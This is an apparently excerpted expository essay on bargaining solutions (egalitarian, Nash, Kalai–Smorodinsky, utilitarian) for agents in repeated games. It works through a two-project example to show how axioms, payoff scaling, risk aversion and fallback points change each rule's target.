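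The argument resembles the one for Kalai–Smorodinsky. In the two-project game, symmetry and weak efficiency select (5, 5) from the square with corners (0, 0), (5, 0), (5, 5) and (0, 5). The actual feasible set, with free disposal, contains this square, so strong monotonicity guarantees each player at least 5. Player 2 can't get more than 5, and can get 5 only if player 1 gets no more than 5, so the solution must be (5, 5).

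Without symmetry, other rules also satisfy the axioms, including the proportional solutions, a family that Kalai characterised. These solutions divide the gains in a fixed ratio, such as 2 to 1, in every game. The egalitarian solution uses a ratio of 1 to 1. Kalai's axioms for the family included continuity, which means that a small change in the feasible set changes the solution only slightly. Carvalho showed in *Proportional Bargaining Solutions, Strictly Comprehensive Sets and the Axiom of Continuity* that continuity follows from the other axioms when the boundary of the feasible set has no horizontal or vertical stretches.

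The tie-break matters on these stretches, where an agent has to choose between full efficiency and strong monotonicity. Take the version of the two-project game in which A gives (9, 3) and B gives (15, 0). With the tie-break, the egalitarian target is (9, 3). If the players then discover a joint action that gives (5, 5), the target moves there and player 1 loses 4 per round. Without the tie-break, the target moves from (3, 3) to (5, 5) and both players gain, but only because the agent had been throwing away 6 units of player 1's payoff per round before the discovery.

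Kalai's theorem also implies that no rule can satisfy weak efficiency, symmetry, strong monotonicity and scale invariance together. Scale invariance includes translation invariance, so such a rule would have to be the egalitarian solution, which isn't scale invariant. An agent that wants a weakly efficient, symmetric rule under which new options never hurt anyone therefore has to compare one player's gains with the other's.

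This conflict depends on requiring symmetry. Kıbrıs describes a dictatorial rule that gives one player as much as possible while leaving the other at the fallback. It satisfies scale invariance, independence and strong monotonicity. It is strongly monotonic because new options can only help the favoured player and never change the other's payoff.

### Agreeing before the facts are known

An agent that expects to meet the same partner in different games could agree on a plan in advance. Suppose a fair coin will decide which player gets the 15 from project B in the two-project game. If the players wait for the coin flip and then apply the Nash solution, each has an equal chance of getting 7.5 or 3.75, for an average of 5.625. The average is 5 under the egalitarian solution, 6 under Kalai–Smorodinsky and 7.5 under the utilitarian rule.

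If the players agree before the coin lands, the problem is symmetric, and all four rules select B regardless of which player it favours. Each player then expects 7.5. Early agreement helps under every rule except the utilitarian one, which would select B even after the coin lands.

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, turned this observation into an axiom. Suppose the players will face game S with probability p and game T otherwise. Let pS + (1 − p)T stand for the pairs of expected payoffs they can reach by choosing one outcome in advance for each game. The concavity axiom requires that

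F(pS + (1 − p)T) ≥ pF(S) + (1 − p)F(T)

for both players, so that neither expects to lose by agreeing early. Myerson proved that an efficient rule that satisfies concavity and independence must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. If the two sides must be equal, so that timing makes no difference at all, efficiency alone is enough to leave only the utilitarian rule. Neither theorem assumes symmetry, so the rule may still give the players unequal weights.

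The Nash solution passes Myerson's test in the coin example but fails it in others. Suppose the coin decides between the usual two-project game and a game in which the only useful joint action pays (4, 1). If the players apply the Nash solution after the toss, they get (7.5, 3.75) or (4, 1), an average of (5.75, 2.375). If they apply it before the toss, the two-project target moves to (6.5, 4.25), which partly offsets player 1's advantage in the (4, 1) game. The expected payoffs are then (5.25, 2.625), so player 1 would rather wait.

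Player 1 also gets slightly less here under Kalai–Smorodinsky, 6.44 instead of 6.5. The egalitarian and utilitarian rules give the same expected payoffs either way, although the egalitarian tie-break can make early agreement a disadvantage in other games.

Myerson's condition makes most sense when players will keep an agreement made before they know whom it will favour. In the coin example, agreeing to choose B whichever player it favours gives each player an expected 7.5, but once the coin has landed, one of them gets nothing from B. That player has no reason to keep the agreement unless it is binding or the players expect more coin tosses. An agent that will play a long series of games with the same partner, with the advantage changing between games, is therefore better placed to use the condition than one that faces a single repeated game.

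### Which axioms suit an agent that plays many games?

Kıbrıs points out that an axiom need not be desirable in every application. Some of these axioms are much more useful than others for an agent that faces unfamiliar games and whose partners may discover new options.

Efficiency is easy to accept because if both players can do better, neither has a reason to keep the current target, except that it may be simpler to follow.

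The case for symmetry is that the agent usually has no grounds for favouring either player. But all four rules use only the payoffs and, apart from the utilitarian rule, the disagreement point. Two games that match in both get the same solution, even if one player does all the work in one of them. Kıbrıs reports that critics have objected to this, and Treutlein objects that the theory ignores how much each player contributes to the joint payoff. If the payoffs don't already account for effort, symmetry could lead an agent to treat a hard worker and a free rider alike.

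Scale invariance is convenient for an agent that plays one game scored in dollars and another in minutes saved, since it doesn't have to convert the scores into a common unit. It is less attractive when the agent has good evidence that one person needs the gains more, because under a scale-invariant rule the solution can't depend on that evidence.

Independence matters because an agent never has a complete list of the options. Nash argued that if two people would accept an outcome as fair from a large set, they should be willing to rule out some of the other outcomes in advance, and so should choose the same outcome from the smaller set. Overlooking an option then changes the choice only if the rule would have chosen that option. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution doesn't guarantee this, because it depends on each player's best possible payoff, which the players may have no intention of reaching.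 It even gives player 1 a reason to look for extreme options, since raising the 70% limit on B increases player 1's payoff although the players never come close to the limit.

The usual objection is that the lost options may not be irrelevant. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, prefers the name "contraction independence" because it doesn't prejudge this. Thomson recalls that Nash himself later expressed misgivings about the axiom, and that R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa criticised it in 1957 because removing options can be biased against one player. The 70% limit removes only outcomes that were especially good for player 1. Someone who thinks a fair deal makes both players give up the same share of the most they could hope to gain will conclude that player 1 should now get less. Treutlein rejects this idea of fairness and doesn't think a better ideal payoff entitles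 a player to more.

Treutlein also describes a result by Terje Lensberg that derives the Nash solution without independence, using a stability axiom for groups instead. Suppose a group has agreed on an outcome, and some members' payoffs are then fixed while the rest renegotiate. Under Lensberg's axiom, the rest should arrive at the payoffs they already had. Only the Nash solution satisfies this axiom together with efficiency, scale invariance and equal treatment of the players. The axiom adds no constraint in a game with just two players, since fixing one player's payoff leaves the other with nobody to negotiate with. An agent in a two-player game therefore has this reason to use the Nash solution only if it wants the same rule for groups of every size.

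Monotonicity matters most when partners can discover things and keep quiet about them. In the example where the Nash solution moves from (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 0.7), if player 2 found the new joint action first, revealing it would lower their own payoff by 0.05 per round and raise player 1's by 0.25. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution removes this incentive for secrecy, but not all others. If player 2 found a way around the 70% limit on project B, they would lose about 0.41 per round by mentioning it. Only the egalitarian solution without the tie-break never gives either player a reason to hide a discovery, and it can give both a reason to disclose it.

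An agent that uses the Nash solution can reduce this problem by treating the existing agreement as the new disagreement point whenever someone finds a new joint action. Starting from (0.75, 0.75), the players would move to about (0.79, 0.76) instead of (1, 0.7), and both would gain. But the result would then depend on the order in which the players discover joint actions, since players who knew about the new one from the start would have chosen (1, 0.7).

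The order makes no difference under the proportional solutions. *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) restates Kalai's axiom of step-by-step negotiations. Under this axiom, the players can solve a smaller problem first, use the answer as the disagreement point for the larger problem, and reach the same outcome as if they had solved the larger problem at once. In the example, the egalitarian solution gives about (0.77, 0.77) either way.

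Rachmilevitch adds a related axiom for players who don't know whether extra options will turn up. It requires that they can agree on a provisional fallback that is better for both than the current one and leaves the final outcome unchanged, whether or not the options appear. The fallback protects them if negotiations break down while they wait, and they don't have to agree on how likely the options are. With a few mild conditions, this axiom characterises the proportional solutions, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fails it. The axiom therefore supports the egalitarian rule, based on a situation close to the one agents actually face.

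The hardest choice is between scale invariance and strong monotonicity. An agent that knows how to compare the players' gains can use the egalitarian rule, which encourages its partner to share discoveries. An agent that can't make that comparison has to accept that some discoveries will leave a player worse off, and then choose between independence, which leads to Nash, and individual monotonicity, which leads to Kalai–Smorodinsky. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to resolve disagreements about the rule by discussing the axioms. Such agents would at least have a specific question to settle, such as whether a limit they never reach should affect the target.

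### When only a few short cycles are available

The theorems assume a convex feasible set, but an agent that restricts itself to patterns its partner can follow may have only a few isolated outcomes to choose from. Rachmilevitch mentions other reasons a set may not be convex, such as the players lacking a randomising device or considering the matter too important to gamble on.

If the players in the two-project game can use only cycles of one or two rounds, the efficient options are A every round, B every round, and alternating between them. Their average payoffs per round are (5, 5), (15, 0) and (10, 2.5), respectively.

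The Nash solution no longer selects a single target, because always A and alternation both have a product of 25. Xu and Yoshihara (2020) note in *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems* that this can happen whenever the set isn't convex. Two agents that both use the Nash solution could then fail to coordinate. If one always chooses A while the other alternates, their choices match only every other round and they average 2.5 each, half of what the worse-off player would get from always A.

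Nash's proof fails at the step that places every feasible payoff pair on or below the line x₁ + x₂ = 2. If the agent rescales payoffs so that always A becomes (1, 1), alternation becomes (2, 0.5), which has the same product, 1, but lies above the line. In a convex set, the players could mix the two options and get a larger product than either, but no mixture is available here.

The egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions have a different problem, which is that a finite list of options may contain no outcome that meets their definitions. Xu and Yoshihara define the egalitarian solution by exactly equal gains and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution by exactly equal shares of each player's ideal payoff. In the two-project game, the players get equal shares only if they choose B in two rounds out of five, so the cycle must last at least five rounds. A designer can instead choose the option that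 maximises the smaller of the two shares. This selects alternation, which gives player 1 67% of their ideal payoff and player 2 50%. The egalitarian version, which maximises the smaller gain, still selects always A, but as with the tie-break, it no longer guarantees that new options never hurt anyone.

Even symmetry can mean either of two requirements. Xu and Yoshihara distinguish treating the players interchangeably from requiring equal payoffs. These requirements are equivalent when the set of payoffs is convex and the rule selects a single outcome. They differ in the concert game with payoffs of (10, 7) and (7, 10) if the players must settle permanently on one joint action. The first allows both concerts, since it only requires that a rule accepting (10, 7) also accept (7, 10). But a rule that requires equal payoffs can't be efficient, because the only joint actions with equal payoffs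 are the ones where the players miss each other and get nothing.

Slightly longer cycles remove most of these difficulties. With cycles of up to three rounds, the players in the two-project game can choose A twice and B once, for average payoffs of about (8.33, 3.33). The product of these payoffs is about 27.8, which breaks the Nash tie. Both players also get at least 55% of their ideal payoffs, so an agent using the modified Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would choose this cycle too. With four rounds, the players can reach the exact Nash target, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky agents disagree again, though by less than one unit of payoff per round.

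## What changes when one player's payoffs are measured on a different scale?

Suppose the payoffs in the two-project game are in dollars, and we convert player 2's to quarters. Project A, which paid (5, 5), now pays (5, 20), and project B still pays (15, 0). The projects haven't changed, and player 2 still ranks every mixture and every gamble the same way. But an agent that looks only at the numbers will choose a different target under two of the four rules.

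The Nash solution is still one round of B in four, because multiplying every product of payoffs by four doesn't change which is largest. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is still two rounds of B in five, because player 2's ideal payoff rises from 5 to 20, by the same factor as the player's other payoffs. Both rules satisfy scale invariance, the axiom that rescaling one player's payoffs doesn't change the target.

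The utilitarian target moves from one end of the efficient edge to the other. B had the larger total on the old scale, 15 against 10, but A's total is larger on the new scale, 25 against 15, so the target is now to choose A in every round.

The egalitarian target moves the opposite way. If the players always choose A, player 1 now gains 5 per round and player 2 gains 20, and adding rounds of B raises player 1's gain. Alternating between A and B makes the gains equal, at an average of 10 each per round on the new scale. For player 2, that is 10 quarters, or $2.50, which is half of what the egalitarian solution gave them before.

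### The general formula

Multiplying player 2's payoffs by a positive number s makes the average payoffs (5 + 10q, 5s(1 − q)), where q is still the share of rounds spent on B. If s is at least 1, the egalitarian target is the point where the two are equal:

5 + 10q = 5s(1 − q), so q = (s − 1)/(s + 2)

In the original units, player 2 then gets 15/(s + 2) per round, which shrinks towards 0 as s grows. If s is below 1, player 2 has the smaller gain under every mixture, and the target stays at always A.

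Each round moved from A to B adds 10 to player 1's payoff and takes 5s from player 2's. The utilitarian target is therefore always B when s is below 2 and always A when s is above 2. When s is exactly 2, every mixture of A and B has the same total payoff.

The table shows what player 2 gets per round, converted back to the original units.

| Scale factor s | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Utilitarian |
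|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3.75 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3 | anything from 0 to 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.75 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 3 | 5 |

Only the ratio between the two scales matters. The targets don't change if we multiply both players' payoffs by the same number, or if we add a constant to all of one player's payoffs, including the fallback.

A larger scale therefore helps a player under the utilitarian rule and hurts that player under the egalitarian one. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) describes the same pattern in dividing goods, where maximising the sum favours whoever's utilities are scaled up the most and maximising the minimum favours whoever's are scaled down the most.

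This holds even when the larger numbers reflect a real difference between the players. Suppose player 2 is poor, and each dollar matters four times as much to them as it does to player 1. A utilitarian agent would then always choose A, which gives player 2 the full $5. An egalitarian agent would count player 2 as gaining a lot from A, and so would cut player 2's earnings to $2.50. Someone who chose the egalitarian rule to protect the poorer player might not expect this. The rule equalises the players' gains from the deal, regardless of how well off they were before it.

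In every row of the table, the Nash target lies between the egalitarian and utilitarian targets or coincides with one of them, as it does in any two-player game with a convex feasible set. At a Nash target on a straight or smoothly curved edge, a small move along the edge raises one player's gain by the same percentage as it lowers the other's. If player 1 has the larger gain, that percentage is a larger amount for player 1. Moving in player 1's favour therefore raises the total, which the utilitarian target maximises, and moving back raises the smaller gain, which the egalitarian target maximises.

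At s = 2, the Nash solution is also egalitarian and utilitarian, because it gives each player 7.5 on that scale and no other mixture has a larger total. The game's payoffs determine this scale, which is the one on which player 1 gains one unit for each unit player 2 loses.

### Comparing one person's gain with another's

An agent that uses the egalitarian or utilitarian rule has to choose a value for s. This requires an interpersonal comparison of utility, because player 2's preferences alone don't determine s.

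An egalitarian agent has to know which player has gained more, while a utilitarian agent has to know how much an extra dollar adds for one player compared with the other. Safra and Samet point out in *An Ordinal Solution to Bargaining Problems with Many Players* that the egalitarian solution survives any order-preserving change to the players' utilities, as long as both players undergo the same change. With both fallbacks at 0, for example, an agent could replace each player's average payoff with its square root and keep the same egalitarian target, since whoever has the smaller payoff also has the smaller square root. But the utilitarian target in the original game would move from always B to alternation, because √10 + √2.5 is about 4.74 and √15 is about 3.87.

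According to *Value Judgements, Positivism and Utility Comparisons in Economics* (2022), economists relied on comparisons of utility between people to justify welfare policies until the early decades of the twentieth century, when positivist philosophy and the economist Lionel Robbins turned the profession against them. The objection is that no observation seems able to show whether such a comparison is correct. If player 2 complains twice as loudly as player 1 about losing a dollar, player 2 may care twice as much or may just complain more readily.

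List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, likens comparing two people's utilities to translating an unknown language. W. V. Quine argued that more than one translation can fit everything the speakers say. List accepts that even the strongest evidence about two people fits more than one comparison of their utilities, but argues that there are non-arbitrary ways to choose one. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* adds that a gap in the evidence doesn't show that there is no fact about how two people's utilities compare.

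There are several ways to compare utility between people. In *Fair Utilitarianism*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021) trace one to Francis Edgeworth, who in 1881 proposed giving equal value to the smallest differences each person can notice. Another uses people's answers to surveys about happiness. Both assume that different people's perceptions are comparable, which is a large part of what sceptics about such comparisons deny.

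John Harsanyi, the main modern defender of comparing payoffs between players, proposed a thought experiment. Someone who doesn't know which player they will be compares being player 1 with a payoff of 15 to being player 2 with a payoff of 5, taking on each player's tastes as well as their circumstances. Harsanyi thought that people can do this through empathy and that everyone would reach the same ranking, which would give a common scale. Fleurbaey and Zuber report that critics dispute this assumption of agreement.

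Harsanyi also proved a theorem that many people cite in support of the utilitarian rule. Suppose a group's ranking of outcomes obeys the standard axioms for choice under risk, and the group ranks one outcome at least as high as another whenever every member does. The ranking must then follow a weighted sum of the members' utilities. But Treutlein notes that the theorem leaves the weights open. In the two-project game, the target is always B if player 2's weight is less than twice player 1's, and always A if it is more. Another objection, which *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* calls the standard one, following the philosopher John Broome, is that the utility numbers may not measure well-being at all.

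An agent can sometimes manage with a rough comparison. If it is confident only that s lies between 3 and 6, the utilitarian target is A throughout that range. The egalitarian target rises from 40% to 62.5% of rounds on B as s increases, and player 2's payoff falls from $3 to about $1.88. But if s could be anywhere between 1.5 and 2.5, a utilitarian agent can't tell whether to aim for A or B, and a mistake leaves player 2 with nothing or player 1 with a third of what they could have had. An egalitarian agent would only have to choose a share of rounds on B between about 14% and 33%.

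### Normalising payoffs to run from 0 to 1

An agent can derive s from the game instead of choosing it. It rescales each player's payoffs so that the fallback is 0 and the ideal payoff is 1, then applies the rule. In the two-project game, this means dividing player 1's payoffs by 15 and player 2's by 5, which gives the same targets as setting s = 3.

If payoffs are normalised so that both players' ideal payoffs are 1, the egalitarian rule becomes the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, because equal gains are then equal shares of the ideal. As expected, the formula above gives q = 2/5 when s = 3.

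The utilitarian rule becomes a new rule. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, gave it its name and showed that it is the only rule to satisfy weakened versions of the axioms Kenneth Arrow had used to study how a society could combine its members' preferences. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, define a version for bargaining, which considers only outcomes that give both players at least their fallbacks and maximises

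(x₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) + (x₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂)

In the two-project game this sum is (4 − q)/3, which is largest at q = 0. The relative utilitarian target is therefore always A, the opposite of the plain utilitarian target. Project A gives player 1 a third of their ideal payoff and player 2 all of theirs, for a total of 1.33, while B gives a total of 1.

Peitler and Schlag's main argument for this rule is that it makes the agent's ranking of outcomes consistent. In the concert game with payoffs of (10, 7) and (7, 10), a Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky agent would rather toss a coin between the two concerts than choose either of them. Under the standard axioms for choice under risk, a coin toss can't be better than both of its possible results, so no ranking that obeys the axioms can produce either solution. This argument is weaker in a repeated game. Alternating between the concerts involves no gamble,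 so an agent can rank it above both "always A" and "always B" without breaking the axioms. The agent would break them if it also ranked a single toss, which would settle the venue permanently, as highly as alternation.

Aziz gives several other reasons to normalise. One is fairness, since giving everyone the same range resembles giving everyone one vote. Another doesn't require comparing different people's payoffs. If an outcome achieves a fraction α of the largest possible normalised sum, no other outcome can give everyone more than 1/α times as much, whatever units anyone uses. For example, suppose the players aim for A in every round but fail to coordinate in a fifth of them, and so average (4, 4). Their normalised sum is 80% of the maximum, so no arrangement would improve both payoffs by more than a quarter.

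The usual objection to normalising payoffs is that the best outcome in a game may matter far more to one player than to the other. Fleurbaey and Zuber cite an example from Luce and Raiffa in which a rich person and a poor person face small gambles over $1. Normalising treats winning the dollar as equally important to both. Defenders such as John Isbell and Uzi Segal reply that the two gains should count the same as a matter of fairness, and that this doesn't imply they feel the same.

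That stipulation can be hard to accept when the stakes are very unequal. Peitler and Schlag describe an example by David Pearce with five children and two options. Under the first option, four of the children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If an agent normalises over these two options alone, each extra toy counts for as much as the fifth child's life, and the first option wins by 4 to 1. Peitler and Schlag propose a second version of the rule that normalises over everything that could conceivably happen, including the death of one of the other children. They recommend this version for public policy but the narrower one for bargaining, because they think a fair deal shouldn't depend on outcomes nobody would agree to. An agent whose partner has far more at stake has reason to doubt that the narrower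 version is the right one for bargaining.

Arrow raised a different problem. Adding an option can change what counts as best, and so change how the agent ranks the existing options. In the two-project game, suppose an outside limit prevents the players from choosing B in more than 40% of rounds. Player 1's ideal payoff is then 9, which amounts to setting s = 1.8, and the relative utilitarian target uses B as much as the limit allows. If the limit rises to 60%, player 1's ideal payoff becomes 11 and s becomes 2.2. The target then switches to always A, which lowers player 1's payoff from 9 to 5.

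Another way to normalise is to equalise the variance of the players' utilities across the possible outcomes. William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord have defended this as a way to give people equal influence over a joint decision. Treutlein objects that maximising the sum of the normalised utilities can leave someone worse off than with no deal. In his example, both players get 0 without a compromise, but the variance method selects an outcome of (−1, 3). Peitler and Schlag's restriction to outcomes at or above the fallbacks would exclude it.

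Fleurbaey and Zuber would drop the best outcome from the calculation, partly because income has no upper limit. They propose scaling utilities so that, at the poverty line, everyone has the same utility and gains the same amount of it from an extra dollar. Anyone below the line then has a stronger claim to an extra dollar than anyone above it. This method suits an agent that knows its partner's income, but a payoff table doesn't include income.

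Researchers who build agents for repeated games often normalise payoffs without discussing how the choice of scale affects the solution. *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (Crandall, 2014) assumes "for simplicity" that each player's payoffs run from 0 to 1 in every game. This is harmless for Crandall's purpose, which is to measure how well an agent does by its own standard. It matters once an agent adds or compares the two players' payoffs, because the designer has then chosen a value of s. The range in a payoff table may also differ from the range between fallback and ideal. In Crandall's prisoner's dilemma, each player's fallback is 0.2, the payoff it can guarantee, and its ideal is about 0.87, the most it can average while the other player still gets 0.2.

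### When the shape of utility changes

So far player 2 has valued money in proportion to its amount. Suppose instead that player 2's utility is the square root of their total earnings. With A in every round, they would earn $100 over 20 rounds, which has a utility of 10. An even chance of $100 or nothing has an expected utility of 5, so player 2 would value it the same as $25 for certain. Economists call such a person risk averse.

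This change does move the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky targets. The Nash solution now maximises (5 + 10q)√(5 − 5q), which is largest at q = 1/2. Player 2's earnings fall from $3.75 per round to $2.50. Kalai–Smorodinsky requires

(1 + 2q)/3 = √(1 − q)

which gives q ≈ 0.53, and player 2's earnings fall from $3 to about $2.35. The egalitarian and utilitarian rules give no answer until someone decides how much of player 1's payoff a unit on the square-root scale is worth.

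Player 2 loses under Nash because the rule balances percentage changes in utility. A 2% drop in player 2's earnings now lowers their utility by only about 1%, so the agent adds more rounds of B. If player 1 had the square-root utility instead, the Nash target would move to always A and player 1 would lose. If both had it, the target would stay at one round of B in four, since the largest product also has the largest square root.

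It matters that player 2 applies the square root to total earnings. If they instead applied it to each round's payment and then averaged the results, A would be worth √5 per round and B would still be worth 0. This would only change the unit, so neither target would move. An agent therefore has to know whether its partner cares about each round separately or about total earnings.

Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981 that risk aversion is a disadvantage when two people divide something and the possible agreements involve no risk. Restating their result, *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) explains that if one person is more risk averse than another about every gamble, any opponent does better against the more risk-averse person under both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions.

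Rausser and Simon show that greater risk aversion need not hurt a player under the Nash solution unless it applies to every gamble. They exclude gambles that could end in no agreement or in a share close to nothing, however narrowly "close" is defined. For almost any bargainer, they can then construct a second one who is more risk averse about all the remaining gambles but gets a better deal against every opponent. A player's attitude to gambles among good outcomes makes no difference under Nash, but their willingness to risk a bad outcome or a breakdown does. A player who finds a meagre deal barely better than none has little to lose by holding out, however cautious they are about everything else.

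The result can also reverse when the agreements are risky. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, consider deals that might leave a player worse off than no agreement would, such as a joint venture that could lose money. A more risk-averse player needs better terms to accept such a deal, and the Nash solution can provide them.

### Why preference order alone is not enough

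The order in which each player ranks the outcomes is the easiest thing to observe, and it doesn't depend on units or attitudes to risk, but it isn't enough to determine the Nash solution. *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017) organises its tests of 25 algorithms around 144 types of game, each defined by how the two players rank four outcomes. It uses payoffs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for both players, and notes that other numbers in the same order can give a different Nash solution. In the two-project game, for example, if B gave player 1 only 8, player 1 would still rank B above A and A above nothing, but the Nash target would be always A.

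Lloyd Shapley proved in 1969 that no acceptable two-player rule can depend only on how each player ranks the outcomes. Safra and Samet sketch the proof, which works by relabelling the payoffs so that the game looks exactly the same but the outcomes have traded places. In the two-project game, the proof can run as follows.

1. Relabel each of player 1's payoffs on the efficient edge from 5 + 10q to 5 + 10q², and each of player 2's from 5 − 5q to 5 − 5q². Both players still rank all the outcomes in the same order, because q² rises whenever q does.
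2. The relabelled edge contains exactly the same pairs of numbers as the original. A rule that looks only at the feasible set and the disagreement point must therefore choose the same pair in both games.
3. If the rule depends only on order, it must also choose the same actual outcome in both games. Suppose it chooses alternation, which pays (10, 2.5). The relabelling turns alternation into (7.5, 3.75), so the rule would have to choose (7.5, 3.75) and (10, 2.5) at once.
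4. The same conflict arises for every mixture except those where q = q², which leaves only always A and always B.

Each of the surviving targets gives one player the most they could get. If the game's efficient edge runs from one axis to the other, the other player gets only their disagreement payoff. The only other points that survive are the disagreement point, which is inefficient, and the ideal point, which is unattainable. This problem arises only with two players. Shapley found an efficient and symmetric rule for three players that uses only the order of each player's preferences, and Safra and Samet extended it to larger groups.

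The relabelling destroys information about risk. *An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property* makes this point with a similar example, in which reshaping one player's utility moves both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes to an even split. De Clippel (2009) shows that the Nash solution depends only on the players' rankings if those rankings cover lotteries as well as sure outcomes. An agent using the Nash solution therefore has to know which gambles its partner would take, but doesn't have to measure how strongly its partner feels about anything.

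## What changes when a player's fallback payoff changes?

Suppose player 1 in the two-project game finds a side job that pays 3 in every round they stay out. This raises player 1's fallback payoff from 0 to 3. Projects A and B pay the same as before, so the efficient outcomes are still the mixtures of A and B, but three of the four rules now give player 1 more.

The egalitarian solution makes the gains equal, so 2 + 10q = 5 − 5q, which gives q = 1/5 and a target of (7, 4). The Nash product, (2 + 10q)(5 − 5q), is largest at q = 2/5, so the Nash target moves to (9, 3). Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, player 1's largest possible gain shrinks from 15 to 12, while player 2's is still 5. Each player must get the same fraction of their largest possible gain, so (2 + 10q)/12 = 1 − q, which gives q = 5/11 and a target of about (9.55, 2.73). The utilitarian target doesn't depend on fallbacks, so it stays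 at (15, 0).

If player 2 has the side job instead, and it pays 2, the disagreement point is (0, 2). The table shows all three cases.

| Disagreement point | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5, 5 | 7.5, 3.75 | 9, 3 | 15, 0 |
| (3, 0) | 7, 4 | 9, 3 | 9.55, 2.73 | 15, 0 |
| (0, 2) | 5, 5 | 5.5, 4.75 | 7.12, 3.94 | 15, 0 |

In the last row, the egalitarian solution leaves the gains unequal, at 5 for player 1 and 3 for player 2. Always choosing A already gives player 2 the most they can get, so their side job doesn't improve their deal.

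In these examples, a higher fallback never hurts the player who has it. Thomson showed in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (1987) that this is true of the best-known solutions, and Bossert lists the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions among them. Thomson also considered the stronger requirement that nobody else should gain. With two players and an efficient rule, the stronger requirement follows from the first, because a change that helps one player can't also help the other.

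The rules differ in how much a player gains from a better fallback. On a straight edge, the Nash solution raises a player's payoff by half of any rise in their fallback, until the target reaches a corner. Kalai–Smorodinsky raises player 1's payoff by only about 0.55 when their fallback rises by 3, but raises player 2's by about 0.94 when theirs rises by 2. Player 2's side job rules out the mixtures that use B the most, which lowers player 1's ideal payoff from 15 to 11. Player 1's side job leaves player 2's ideal payoff unchanged, because player 2's favourite option, always A, gives player 1 more than the side job does.

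Fallbacks can also rise because the players have begun to cooperate. Suppose they play their target in half of the rounds, stay out in the rest, and then treat those average payoffs as the new disagreement point. From a starting point of (0, 0), the Kalai–Smorodinsky target moves from (9, 3) to about (8.38, 3.31), so player 1 would lose by agreeing to start halfway. The Nash and egalitarian targets don't move. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) uses this stability as one of the axioms that characterise the weighted egalitarian solutions. Another of the axioms requires a player's payoff to fall whenever someone else's fallback rises. The Nash solution violates this axiom at corners. Once player 2's fallback reaches 2.5, the target is always A, so further rises don't reduce player 1's payoff.

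### Keeping the utilitarian rule above the fallbacks

With fallbacks of (0, 2), player 2 would have to give up a side job that pays 2 and get nothing in return under the utilitarian target. The target therefore fails individual rationality, the requirement that a solution give each player at least their fallback.

The repair mentioned earlier is to consider only outcomes that meet this requirement. Thomson's survey *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* calls it "individual-rationality constrained utilitarianism". Here player 2 needs 5 − 5q to be at least 2, so the players can choose B in at most 60% of rounds. The sum still rises with every round of B, so the rule selects the 60% limit, which gives (11, 2).

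Player 2 now gets the same payoff whether or not it agrees, so it will refuse if the agent has guessed its fallback even slightly too low. A designer can add a margin, for example by requiring that each player gain at least 0.5, which moves the target to (10, 2.5).

The repair also makes the rule very sensitive to player 2's fallback payoff. Each one-unit increase in that fallback raises player 2's payoff by one unit and lowers player 1's by two. Under the Nash solution, player 2's payoff would rise by only half a unit.

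A broader version of the same principle is that a solution should depend only on outcomes that give each player at least their fallback. *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* explains that voluntary behaviour can't lead to any other outcome. This supports the restricted definition of the ideal point. If an agent set player 1's ideal payoff at 15, the payoff from always B, which player 2 would never accept, the Kalai–Smorodinsky target would be about (7.86, 3.57) instead of (7.12, 3.94). Player 2 would lose 0.37 per round.

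### What counts as "no agreement"?

A player's fallback is clear when it is a side job, because the player can take it whatever the other does. In many repeated games, the players still affect each other after a proposal fails, so an agent has to decide which payoffs to treat as the disagreement point. The game below, a prisoner's dilemma in which player 1 can also sabotage player 2, shows how much this choice matters.

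| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 4, 4 | 2, 6 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| **Player 1 sabotages** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |

Every efficient outcome has a total payoff of 8 and lies between (2, 6) and (6, 2). The egalitarian and Nash solutions both split the gains equally, so as long as the result is in this range, player 1 gets

x₁ = (8 + d₁ − d₂)/2

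Four disagreement points are plausible, and each leads to a different target.

| Disagreement point | Payoffs | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Security levels | 3, 0 | 5.5, 2.5 |
| One-shot equilibrium | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Play so far (example below) | 3.75, 2.75 | 4.5, 3.5 |
| Chosen threats | 2, 0 | 5, 3 |

Security levels are easy to compute, and they determine which targets the players can sustain by threatening retaliation. But the pair (3, 0) cannot occur in this game, because player 1 can hold player 2 to 0 only by sabotaging, and then player 1 gets 2. The pair combines the lowest payoff that each player can be forced to accept, as if both could punish and defend themselves at the same time.

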